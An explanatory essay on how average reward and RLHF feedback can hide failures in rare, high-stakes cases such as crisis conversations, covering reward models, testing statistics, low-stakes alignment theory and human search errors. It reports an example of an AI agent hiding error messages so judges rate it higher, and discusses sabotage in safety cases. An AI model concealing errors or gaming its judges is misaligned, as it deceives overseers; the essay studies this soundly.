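# Feedback quality in rare, high-stakes states and what average reward fails to show

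## What are average reward, feedback and rare high-stakes states?

Average reward is the mean score an AI system earns across the situations it meets, with each situation counted as often as it occurs. Chatbot developers train a system to raise its average, then describe how good the finished system is with another average, such as a mean rating or overall accuracy. The scores come from feedback, which is any judgment of the system's behaviour, by a person or an AI, that is used to train or evaluate it. A rare high-stakes state is a situation that seldom occurs and in which one wrong action can do serious harm, such as a chatbot's conversation with someone who is considering suicide. These conversations are a tiny share of the total, so how a system handles them hardly affects its average.

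### States, actions, policies and rewards

These terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and error. A state is the situation in which the system acts, an action is what it does there, and a reward is a number that scores the action. The system's policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching at random. After many trials, it learns a policy of turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

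For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, up to and including the user's latest message (the prompt). The action is the whole reply, and the policy is the language model itself, which assigns some probability to every reply it could produce. The thermostat's actions change the temperature it will measure a minute later, but the usual training set-up for chatbots ignores such effects. It treats one prompt and one reply as a complete episode, with a single reward for the whole reply. This simplification is convenient, but it fits badly when a conversation goes wrong slowly over fifty messages.

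Average reward is then a weighted sum:

J = Σₛ p(s) · r(s)

Here J is the average reward and s is a state. The weight p(s) is the probability of that state, meaning its share of all the states the system meets. The reward r(s) is what the system earns in that state, averaged over the replies its policy might give there. Σₛ means that the products p(s) × r(s) are added up over all states. If 70% of prompts ask for help with writing and earn 0.9 on average, and the other 30% ask about computer code and earn 0.8, then J = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

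Nobody can carry out this sum for a real chatbot, because there are far too many possible conversations. As Lambert explains, developers instead estimate it by drawing a batch of prompts, having the model reply to each, scoring the replies and taking the plain mean. How often a state is drawn determines its weight, so a state that makes up one case in ten thousand turns up about once in ten thousand draws. The weights therefore depend on where the prompts come from. In training, p(s) describes a dataset that developers have assembled, which can include more crisis conversations than real users would supply. An average is hard to interpret without knowing which mixture of states it covers.

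### How feedback becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward from people's judgments, because no one can write a formula for a good summary or a good reply to a frightened person. The standard method dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022.

Developers first take a model that can only continue text and train it to imitate good answers to example questions (about 10,000 examples in InstructGPT's case) until it responds to requests as an assistant would.

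Next, the model produces several replies to the same prompt, and a person judges which are better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Much of the method's appeal is that someone who could not write a good answer can often still recognise the better of two. However, a comparison is only relative, so the preferred reply may still be poor.

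The comparisons serve to train a reward model, a second language model whose output is a single number. Developers fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the judge's choice:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two replies, and the function σ turns their difference into the probability that the judge prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. The penalty for each comparison in the data is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual choice. Training adjusts the model to minimize the mean penalty.

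Finally, developers train the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot replies to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the replies, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the model they started with, because the reward model only approximates what people want. Without some restraint, the chatbot can produce text that scores well but isn't good.

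The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that companies rarely go through these steps only once and keep updating the comparisons, test prompts and reward models. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

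The reward model is also fitted to an average, taken over comparisons, so kinds of prompts that seldom appear in the data have little influence on it. Developers normally use comparisons without any record of how much was at stake, so a choice between two lasagne recipes is treated as the same sort of entry as a choice between two replies to a suicidal user. Some interfaces ask judges how strongly they prefer one reply, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers usually keep only the winner and the loser. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its training took account of the strength of preference, but the team dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

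### AI judges, and judgment as evaluation

The judge can also be an AI model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model reads two replies and a written principle, then picks the reply that fits the principle better. Training uses this choice as it would use a person's. More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. An AI judge checks a reply against the list, and the result serves as the reward. Cost explains a large part of the shift from human to AI judges. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

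The two sources also err differently. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise and more bias. Noise is random error that tends to cancel out as comparisons accumulate, but bias is a repeated mistake that more data from the same judge doesn't remove. This rule is a practitioner's generalisation, not a measurement, and people also share biases, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. Still, it is a reason to examine human and AI feedback separately in dangerous cases.

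People are still involved in the process. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card*, released with the model in 2026, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among the tasks of the company's paid workers. Developers don't need a judge for some tasks, because a program can check a sum or run code to see whether it works, but a reply to someone in distress can't be checked this way.

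Developers also use these kinds of judgment to evaluate the models they have trained. In an experiment reported in *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained a small language model on 1,204 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health questions, and tested it on 500 others. One AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored the replies in both training and testing. The test was partly independent, because experts wrote its criteria while an automatic method produced the training criteria. But a mistake that this judge tends to overlook could earn full reward in training and then pass the test. The researchers report the result as a mean over three replies to each prompt and then over all 500 prompts.

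### Rare, hard to judge, costly to get wrong

A case may be rare, it may be hard to judge, and an error in it may have serious consequences. Each of these properties can occur without the others, though discussions of dangerous cases often treat them as one.

A request can be rare without being high-stakes or hard to check. For example, users hardly ever ask to convert 20 degrees Réaumur, an obsolete temperature scale, to Celsius. Anyone can check that the answer is 25, and a wrong answer would do little or no harm.

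Even a common task where failure usually wastes only an afternoon, such as installing software on a home computer, can be hard to judge. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an example in which an AI agent tries to install graphics drivers and fails. In one version the error message appears on the screen, and in another the agent redirects the message so that nobody will see it. A judge who sees only the screen prefers the second version, so training on that preference rewards hiding errors. Lang and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of human judges, that when judges see only part of what happened, standard RLHF maximises the reward people believe the system has earned, which can differ from what it has actually earned. The proof does not establish how often this happens in practice, but it does mean that the r(s) in an average is a judged reward,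 and the true reward may be lower.

The question of how much paracetamol an adult may take in a day is high-stakes but neither rare nor hard to judge. A reply that is wrong by a factor of ten could kill someone, but people ask the question often, and a judge can find the answer on the packet.

The harm an error does depends partly on timing. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. In the formal version, ρ is the most that a single decision can change the outcome, and k is the number of decisions that go by before developers can retrain the system on what has happened. The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before anyone corrects it, and the setting is low-stakes when this is small compared with everything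 of value at stake. Average reward is a good target in such settings. For example, a chatbot that suggests dull birthday messages for a week does little harm, and the next round of training can correct it. Christiano separates out the low-stakes problem because it is easier to work on, and leaves catastrophes as a different problem.

Conversations with users in crisis have all three properties. They are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations containing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Replies are hard to judge because the signs can be indirect and even clinicians sometimes disagree about the best reply. Mistakes can also do serious and irreversible harm, since retraining the model later cannot help a person who has died.

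A rare high-stakes state is defined by how rarely it occurs and how serious a mistake there would be. The definition rightly leaves out difficulty, because including it would make it true by definition that judges struggle in such states.

### Two claims and an invented example

One claim is that human and AI judges give worse feedback on rare, high-stakes states because they make more mistakes about them than about ordinary cases. The other is that averages hide this, so a system can look good while behaving dangerously where it matters most.

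Neither claim implies the other. Even if judges were equally accurate everywhere, a chatbot could handle crises badly because it had too little practice with them, while its average reward looked fine. Or judges might be poor at assessing crisis replies, and the chatbot might still do well by applying what it had learned from other conversations.

The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the claim about feedback means comparing judges' error rates across kinds of cases, which requires a standard for errors that is better than the judges' own verdicts. Agreement between judges is the usual substitute, but judges can agree and all be wrong. The test also has to separate the effects of rarity and high stakes from those of difficulty. If judges do badly in crises only because the cases are hard, they should do just as badly in common, harmless cases of equal difficulty. The claim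 about averages is partly arithmetic, but whether good averages have hidden dangerous behaviour in systems that people used is an empirical question.

Suppose a chatbot holds one million conversations and the user is in crisis in 1,000 of them, or 0.1%. These figures are invented, but the share is of the same order as OpenAI's estimate. In the formula, crisis conversations then have a weight of p = 0.001 and all the others together a weight of 0.999. A judge gives each conversation a 1 if the chatbot seems to have handled it well and a 0 if not, so the average reward is the share of conversations the judge approved. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a good one, that conversation also gets a 1, which raises the average. This is an oversight failure, meaning harmful behaviour that the people or systems checking it miss or score as good.

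## How can a high average go with failure in rare states?

Two chatbots, A and B, each hold the million conversations of the invented example, and in 1,000 of them the user is in crisis. System A handles 90% of conversations well, whatever their kind. System B handles 91% of ordinary conversations well but only 10% of crises. Their average rewards are:

A: 0.999 × 0.90 + 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.900

B: 0.999 × 0.91 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.909

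B has the higher average. It fails in 9,990 fewer ordinary conversations than A but in 800 more crises. Each failure counts equally in the average, so B shows a net gain of 9,190 conversations.

Because crises are rare, a fall of 80 percentage points in crisis performance lowers the average by only 0.0008. An improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point in ordinary conversations makes up for it. Failing in every crisis would lower the average by at most 0.001.

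Now count each point lost in a crisis 100 times. The weighted losses are:

A: 0.999 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.110

B: 0.999 × 0.09 + 100 × 0.001 × 0.90 = 0.180

Lower is better here, so the ranking reverses. The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but A comes out ahead at any weight above about 12.5, because B avoids about 12.5 ordinary failures for each crisis failure it adds (9,990 ÷ 800). A is therefore the better choice if mishandling a suicidal user is worse than writing thirteen clumsy emails.

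### Scores with a floor

B's failure stays hidden when the scores are bounded, when the sample contains no crises, or when the judges score harmful replies as good. Averaging alone does not hide it, because an average of correctly scaled harms, such as the weighted loss, would show it.

A judge who can only approve or disapprove cannot record that one bad reply is a hundred times worse than another. A five-star rating has the same defect, because a merely useless reply may already get one star, which leaves no lower rating for a much worse one.

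Reward-model scores have no lower limit, but the gap between two scores reflects only how often judges prefer one reply to the other, not how much harm the worse reply would do. The gap grows slowly as judges agree more, from two points at 88% agreement to about seven at 99.9%.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out a similar problem with theoretical results in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. These results usually measure how far a system falls short of the best possible one, which does not separate a slightly disappointing system from a ruinous one. They propose two other reference points. Baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the system. Orthogonal value is what they would get if events were unrelated to human preferences, roughly a world without the improvements people have made to it. A robot that knocks over a vase falls just below the baseline,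 while a catastrophe falls much further, towards the orthogonal value.

Performance in this definition is still an expected value, an average over possible outcomes. A 1% chance of losing the whole range between the two reference points therefore counts the same as a certain loss of 1% of that range. People who reject that equivalence have a reason to replace the average with a measure of the worst outcomes, such as CVaR. For everyone else, the average is enough if the harms are on the right scale.

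### What a clean sample can rule out

Weighting crisis failures by 100 has no effect when the sample contains no crises. The chance that 1,000 randomly chosen conversations include none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In such samples, B's weighted loss is about 0.09 and A's is about 0.10, so B looks better again.

Even a large sample with no failures leaves some risk open. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that remains plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

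(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives this exact limit for small medical trials. Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above roughly 3 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above one in a million takes about three million such trials.

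The rule is old, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the seminal discussion of why zero observed events does not mean zero risk. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. But the bound is only the highest rate the trial could not exclude, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it may be far above the true rate, which makes it a poor estimate of what will happen. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the bound is 1%, even if the drug never causes seizures.

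AI tests are often much too small to detect rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful output would pass a test without producing any. The test sizes include those of two public collections, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and part of SafetyBench (2,100 questions).

| True rate of harmful output | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
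|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

As the top row shows, a test of 520 prompts will almost certainly catch a model that misbehaves once in a hundred prompts, and Kaur rightly objects to dismissing safety benchmarks altogether. But a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 prompts passes the same test 95% of the time. A clean run on AdvBench supports only an upper bound of about one in 174 on the rate of misbehavior.

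Kaur also calculates how the severity of an error changes the amount of testing required. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely. Release becomes the better choice after 9,204 clean trials. If the harm is ten times rarer, the number rises about tenfold, to 92,097. If the error is instead ten times worse, Kaur's formula gives about 13,800, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the severity. Rarity therefore increases the testing required more than severity does, but this comparison keeps the two candidate rates fixed as severity rises. A regulator who wants to keep the expected harm constant must instead rule out lower rates, and the number of trials then rises in proportion to the severity.

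These figures assume independent trials. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others well too. If prompts come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, Kaur's approximate correction implies that 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound then rises to roughly one in 50.

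The choice of what to count as a trial also matters. In a test that Anthropic published for its Claude 2 model, judges flagged 4 of 328 prompts. But the company had sampled five replies to each prompt, and Kaur points out that readers cannot tell from the published numbers what share of the replies was harmful. Users would want to know that share because they receive replies.

A larger problem is a test sample that doesn't represent real use. If a failure occurs only in a kind of conversation that the test leaves out, the rule of three bounds the failure rate on the test but not in real use. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use. Prompts written as attacks may be much closer to what real attackers send, but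 Kaur had no large public record of attacks to check this.

Choosing cases deliberately can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. A thousand trials on crisis conversations without a failure bound the failure rate within crises at 0.3%. Since crises are 0.1% of all conversations, crisis failures occur in at most about 3 in a million conversations. Reaching the same bound with random conversations would take a million trials. Importance sampling uses this advantage by drawing rare cases more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards.

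A clean record on single attempts is also weaker evidence about many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, analyse tests in which an evaluator starts an AI agent at each stage of a dangerous task. In their example, the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten tries at each. From this record, they calculate how many further tries the agent can have while its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The result is at least 169 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

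If each of four stages has a small success probability p, the chance of finishing all of them within B tries is roughly B × p⁴ when failures erase progress and (B × p)⁴ / 24 when they do not. Doubling the number of tries therefore doubles the risk in the first case but multiplies it by 16 in the second. A test result that is reassuring for a deployment where failures erase progress may be nearly worthless for one where progress is kept.

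### Fifty comparisons in fifty thousand

Training data has a similar shortage of rare cases. Of 50,000 randomly chosen comparisons, about 50 concern crises. A reward model that gets all 50 wrong loses 0.1 percentage points of accuracy compared with one that gets them all right. On a test set of 2,000 comparisons, the difference would be about two items, too few to distinguish from sampling error.

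Reward models are trained to reduce their loss, and accuracy is only a by-product. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. At the start, when the model gives both replies equal scores, every comparison has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Crises, which are 0.1% of the comparisons, then make up 0.1% of the total loss.

The crisis comparisons' share of the total loss can grow, because the logarithmic loss is larger for confident mistakes. Suppose training lowers the mean loss on ordinary comparisons to 0.50, but the model still scores the wrong reply two points higher in every crisis comparison. Each crisis comparison then has a loss of 2.13. The 50 of them together account for about 0.4% of the total loss, and the mean loss over all the data is 0.502.

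Training adjusts the model according to the slope of the loss. For one comparison, the size of this slope is 1 − P, so it can never exceed 1, however wrong the model is and however much harm the error would do. The slope is already 0.5 when the model is undecided, so a crisis comparison can push two scores apart at most twice as hard as an undecided choice between recipes. Also, if developers train on random batches of 64 comparisons, about 94% of the batches contain no crisis.

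A small pull can still be enough if nothing opposes it. A large reward model may learn to recognise crises and treat them separately, in which case 50 examples could teach it a good deal. The danger is greatest when crises and ordinary conversations share a feature that should count in opposite directions. Take a toy reward model with a single adjustable number, the bonus for doing what the user asks. Judges prefer the compliant reply in 80% of ordinary comparisons and in 10% of crises. The best fit to the pooled data has to match the overall frequency:

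0.999 × 0.80 + 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.7993

The bonus that produces this frequency is 1.382 points, compared with 1.386 if the data had contained no crises. With this bonus, the toy model predicts that judges will prefer the compliant reply in a crisis 80% of the time, but they actually do so 10% of the time. All the feedback was correct, but too little of it came from crises to change the bonus much. Real reward models are far more flexible, so how closely they behave like this one has to be tested.

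### Harm that the judge scores as good

Even a correct scale and a large sample can't make up for wrong feedback. If judges approve every harmful reply in a crisis, both systems appear to have no crisis failures. B's weighted loss is then 0.090 and A's is 0.100, so B ranks higher, and it would do so even if each crisis failure counted a million times.

Even better judges than these could get the ranking wrong. Suppose they miss the same share of harmful crisis replies from both systems. With the correct weight of 100, A stays ahead only if they catch more than about one in eight. With a weight of 20, they would have to catch more than about five in eight. Collecting more conversations would not help, because a consistent bias does not average out.

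### When average performance is enough

The average is a sound guide in Christiano's low-stakes setting, where ρ caps the effect of one decision and k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. Regret over T decisions is the utility an aligned system would have achieved minus the utility the actual system achieved. Christiano's goal is to keep regret to at most a constant times ρk√T.

The square root makes this attractive. When T grows a hundredfold, total regret grows only tenfold, so regret per decision falls to a tenth of what it was. If the system operates for long enough, its average performance approaches that of the aligned system.

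The argument begins by breaking the total into separate decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at decision t and behaves as an aligned system would from then on. This counts the long-term consequences of y as well as the immediate ones. Now start from a history in which every decision is aligned, and replace the aligned outputs with the actual ones, one at a time. Each replacement costs the difference between the two outputs at that point, and after T replacements what remains is the actual history. Hence:

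regret = Σₜ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)]

Here y*ₜ is the aligned output and yₜ is the actual output. No term exceeds ρ. If developers could compute Uₜ, they could use each term as a training loss.

A result from online learning, the theory of systems that keep learning while they act, then limits the sum. The standard way to train such a system is gradient descent, which moves the system's parameters after each loss a small step in the direction that would have lowered that loss. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives a regret bound for gradient descent of (3/2)GD√T, where D is the width of the space of allowed parameters and G is the steepest slope of any loss.

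The √T comes from a compromise on step size. With a fixed step size η, regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. The first term is large when steps are small, because the system takes a long time to reach good parameters. The second is large when steps are big, because each new loss changes the parameters too much. Setting η = D/(G√T) makes the two terms equal, and they add up to GD√T. The extra factor of 3/2 comes from using a step size that can be set without knowing T in advance.

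This bound holds even when later losses are nothing like earlier ones, so Christiano can set aside the problem of new situations. If users start asking for something unfamiliar, the system may do badly for a while, but developers retrain it on what happened, and because the stakes are low, the delay does little harm.

The bound can grow more slowly with k than Christiano's formula suggests. Christiano argues the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to work similarly. For convex losses with a constant delay of k decisions, another textbook, *Online Learning* (2019), gives an optimal bound of order √(kT) rather than k√T. *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* (Qiu, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of roughly √(T + total delay) for varying delays, which agrees with the textbook's bound when every delay is k.

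The improvement is large in practice. Suppose a chatbot makes a billion decisions (T) and developers retrain it after every million (k). Leaving out constants, k√T is about 32 billion, which is more than the number of decisions, so that bound allows the worst possible performance on every decision. The sharper bound, √(kT), is about 32 million, or 3% of the worst case.

All of these bounds require convex losses. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a loss is also a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so the theorem does not apply to any real chatbot. Christiano acknowledges this and offers the weaker argument that if training cannot find the best parameters, this should hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike, and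 that the fair comparison is with the best system that training could find.

This is reasonable if the question is whether alignment causes any additional loss, but less convincing if the question is whether to deploy the system at all. The alternative may then be a human helpline or no chatbot, and the best system that training can find might be worse than either. Marklund and colleagues' baseline value would show that, but regret against another trained system would not.

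### When one decision cannot be undone

If a single decision can destroy most of what is at stake, ρ is nearly as large as the total. The bound ρk√T is then larger than the total that could be lost, so although it still holds, it doesn't rule out any possible loss.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) attribute the problem to the standard goal of online learning, which is to shrink average regret to zero. A system can meet this goal and still make any number of serious mistakes. When a mistake is irreparable, they argue, the system should instead maximise its chance of getting through every decision without a catastrophe. That chance is the product of the chances for each decision, so a low chance at any one decision makes the overall chance low.

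Average performance can approach perfection over longer runs even as catastrophe becomes more certain. Suppose a system makes T decisions, each with a 1/√T risk of catastrophe. The risk per decision is 1% for 10,000 decisions and 0.1% for a million, so the average is better over the longer run. But the expected number of catastrophes, if the system could continue after one, rises from 100 to 1,000, and the chance of avoiding them all falls from about e⁻¹⁰⁰ to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

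Trial and error can't solve this. A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the system can find out which is which only by trying one. Some theoretical work gets around this by comparing the system only with what was still achievable after its earlier mistakes, but then a system that has entered Hell counts as performing perfectly.

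In both papers, the system can ask a mentor what to do. The earlier one proves that, in the worst case, a system that asks too rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. It also gives an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both approach zero, assuming that the mentor's behaviour is learnable and that advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. The later paper extends the approach to systems that must earn a high reward as well as stay safe.

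These guarantees cover irreversible decisions, but they weaken quickly as situations become more complex. In the later paper, the bound on regret grows with the number of decisions raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The exponent is 0.75 when n = 1 and 0.995 when n = 100. With n = 100, the bound after a billion decisions is still about 90% of the worst case, ignoring constants, and a conversation probably takes more than 100 numbers to describe. The approach also depends on a mentor who gives good advice in unfamiliar situations.

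A setting in which a chatbot talks to people in crisis could pass Christiano's test even though each death is irreversible, because one death might count as a small part of everything the service does for hundreds of millions of users. But if ρ is one life, a regret of order ρk√T allows the number of deaths to grow without limit, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of conversations. Whether that is acceptable is an ethical question that the mathematics doesn't settle.

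### A safety case that relies on low stakes

The low-stakes assumption has since appeared in proposals for showing that advanced AI is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument for the safety of an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers would train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a human, or a model imitating one, decides which is right. They would continue this training while the agent worked.

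Buhl and colleagues argue that the agent's error rate would stay below some level ε, and that its surroundings would make a few errors harmless. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and loses its memory when the developers reset the data centre. To sabotage the research, it would have to take at least Z bad actions within one run.

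Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run contains 1,000 actions and the error rate ε is 1%, so about ten actions are bad. If sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the errors are independent, it will practically never happen. If it takes only one, the chance that a run contains a bad action is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. The average error rate is the same in both cases. Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, and they think the low-stakes claim probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

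They also extend Christiano's bound to allow for imperfect feedback. If training leaves the system wrong in a share ε′ of cases, regret is of order:

ρk√T + ρε′T

The added term grows in proportion to T, so regret per decision levels off at about ρε′ instead of falling to zero. Retraining cannot remove it, because the judges would approve the same mistakes again. Low-stakes settings can also end badly in this way. Christiano warns that even if no single decision matters much, things can deteriorate in many small ways that people do not understand.

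The harm represented by the added term depends on which cases the mistakes occur in. Buhl and colleagues cautiously treat every error as the worst possible one. Elsewhere they suggest, as a plausible guess, that people may err less when an error would be more severe, so the remaining errors would be inconsequential. This is the opposite of the claim that feedback is worst in dangerous cases, and if the guess is wrong, a small ε′ is much less reassuring than it looks.

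Three of the sketch's four authors later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which describes a weakness in using AI for alignment research, the kind of work they had hoped to treat as low-stakes. The paper considers research agents that don't intend sabotage but make mistakes that reviewers overlook. Their research produces an assessment of whether the next AI system is safe to deploy. Most fields correct their errors by trying things and seeing what goes wrong, but an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

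Each step in the research might be low-stakes even though the decision at the end is high-stakes. Bowkis and colleagues also expect the mistakes to be correlated, because the agents share training data and parameters, and because training for human approval leaves behind the errors people are least likely to catch. A calculation that treats bad actions as independent would therefore understate the risk. If ten papers all find the next system safe but rest on the same mistake, they may provide much less evidence than ten independent papers.

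## Do people miss bad cases more often when such cases are rare?

People who search images for targets miss a larger share of them when they are rare, even if the targets are no harder to see. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. When the share of images with a tool fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, as Chen and Howe (2016) recount in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

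Older experiments on vigilance showed that people overlook rare signals that appear briefly. In search experiments like Wolfe's, the image stays on the screen until the volunteer moves on, so a moment's inattention cannot fully explain the misses. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains that the team tested ordinary volunteers because experts would take too long to read enough images. At 2% prevalence, a thousand images contain only 20 targets, and a radiologist takes a year to read thousands of cases.

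The volunteers also raised fewer false alarms, meaning reports of a tool that was not there. This suggests they could still tell tools from clutter but wanted more evidence before reporting one.

### Discrimination and criterion

Signal detection theory separates these two possibilities. Suppose that each case leaves the judge with an impression of some strength x, and that the judge reports a target whenever x exceeds a threshold c, the criterion. Impressions vary from case to case. For non-targets they follow a bell curve centred on −d′/2, and for targets they follow one centred on +d′/2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two centres is d′, which measures how well the judge can discriminate. The error rates are then:

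miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false alarm rate = Φ(−c − d′/2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With d′ = 2, three criteria give these results:

| Criterion | Misses | False alarms | Overall accuracy if 1% of cases are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 0.8 | 42% | 4% | 96% |
| 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% | 99% |

Moving the criterion from 0 to 0.8 raises misses from 16% to 42% and cuts false alarms from 16% to 4%, although the judge's ability to tell targets from non-targets hasn't changed. Because there are 99 non-targets for every target, overall accuracy goes up, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would think the judge had improved.

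A judge who wants as few errors as possible should in fact choose a criterion of 2.3. An impression of strength x multiplies the odds that a case is a target by e^(d′x), and reporting a target is the better bet once those odds pass even. If p is the prevalence, this happens at:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

For p = 0.01 and d′ = 2, the criterion c is 2.3, and the judge misses nine targets in ten. If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes ln((1 − p)/(pk)) / d′. This equals 0 when k = 99 at 1% prevalence, and when k = 999 at 0.1% prevalence, the share of crises in the invented example. The severity of a miss can therefore fully offset the caution about reporting targets that rarity justifies. The low-prevalence effect does harm when people adjust for rarity but not enough for severity.

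### Evidence from 62 comparisons

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between search at low prevalence (1–30%) and search at medium prevalence (40–60%). It reported the differences as Hedges' g, which is measured in standard deviations.

When targets were rare, the criterion shifted strongly towards "no target" (g = −1.80, 95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). Discrimination did not reliably change (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Results varied widely between studies, and Caruso and colleagues predict that a new study would find a criterion shift between −3.50 and −0.10, a range that runs from a very large effect to almost none.

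The shift was about 0.97 standard deviations larger in studies that told participants after every trial whether they had been right than in studies without feedback, though the interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86. This is probably because, when targets are rare, participants are most often told that "no target" was correct, which teaches them to expect no target. Feedback given only after a block of trials had no detectable effect, but all six estimates for this kind of feedback came from one publication.

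The shift was also larger when prevalence fell further. The fitted trend implies a shift about 1.2 standard deviations larger for a 48-percentage-point drop than for a 25-point drop. Caruso and colleagues detected no effect of expertise, type of image or time limit.

Smaller studies reported bigger shifts, which can happen when null results from such studies go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are the more likely cause. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects because the rest lacked the necessary data. A large, careful study would probably find a shift smaller than 1.80, but almost certainly in the same direction. The range of prevalence is a bigger limitation for this report. Most of the low-prevalence conditions fell between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%, even though prevalence is below 1% in cancer screening, baggage checks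 and crisis conversations.

### Experts and very rare targets

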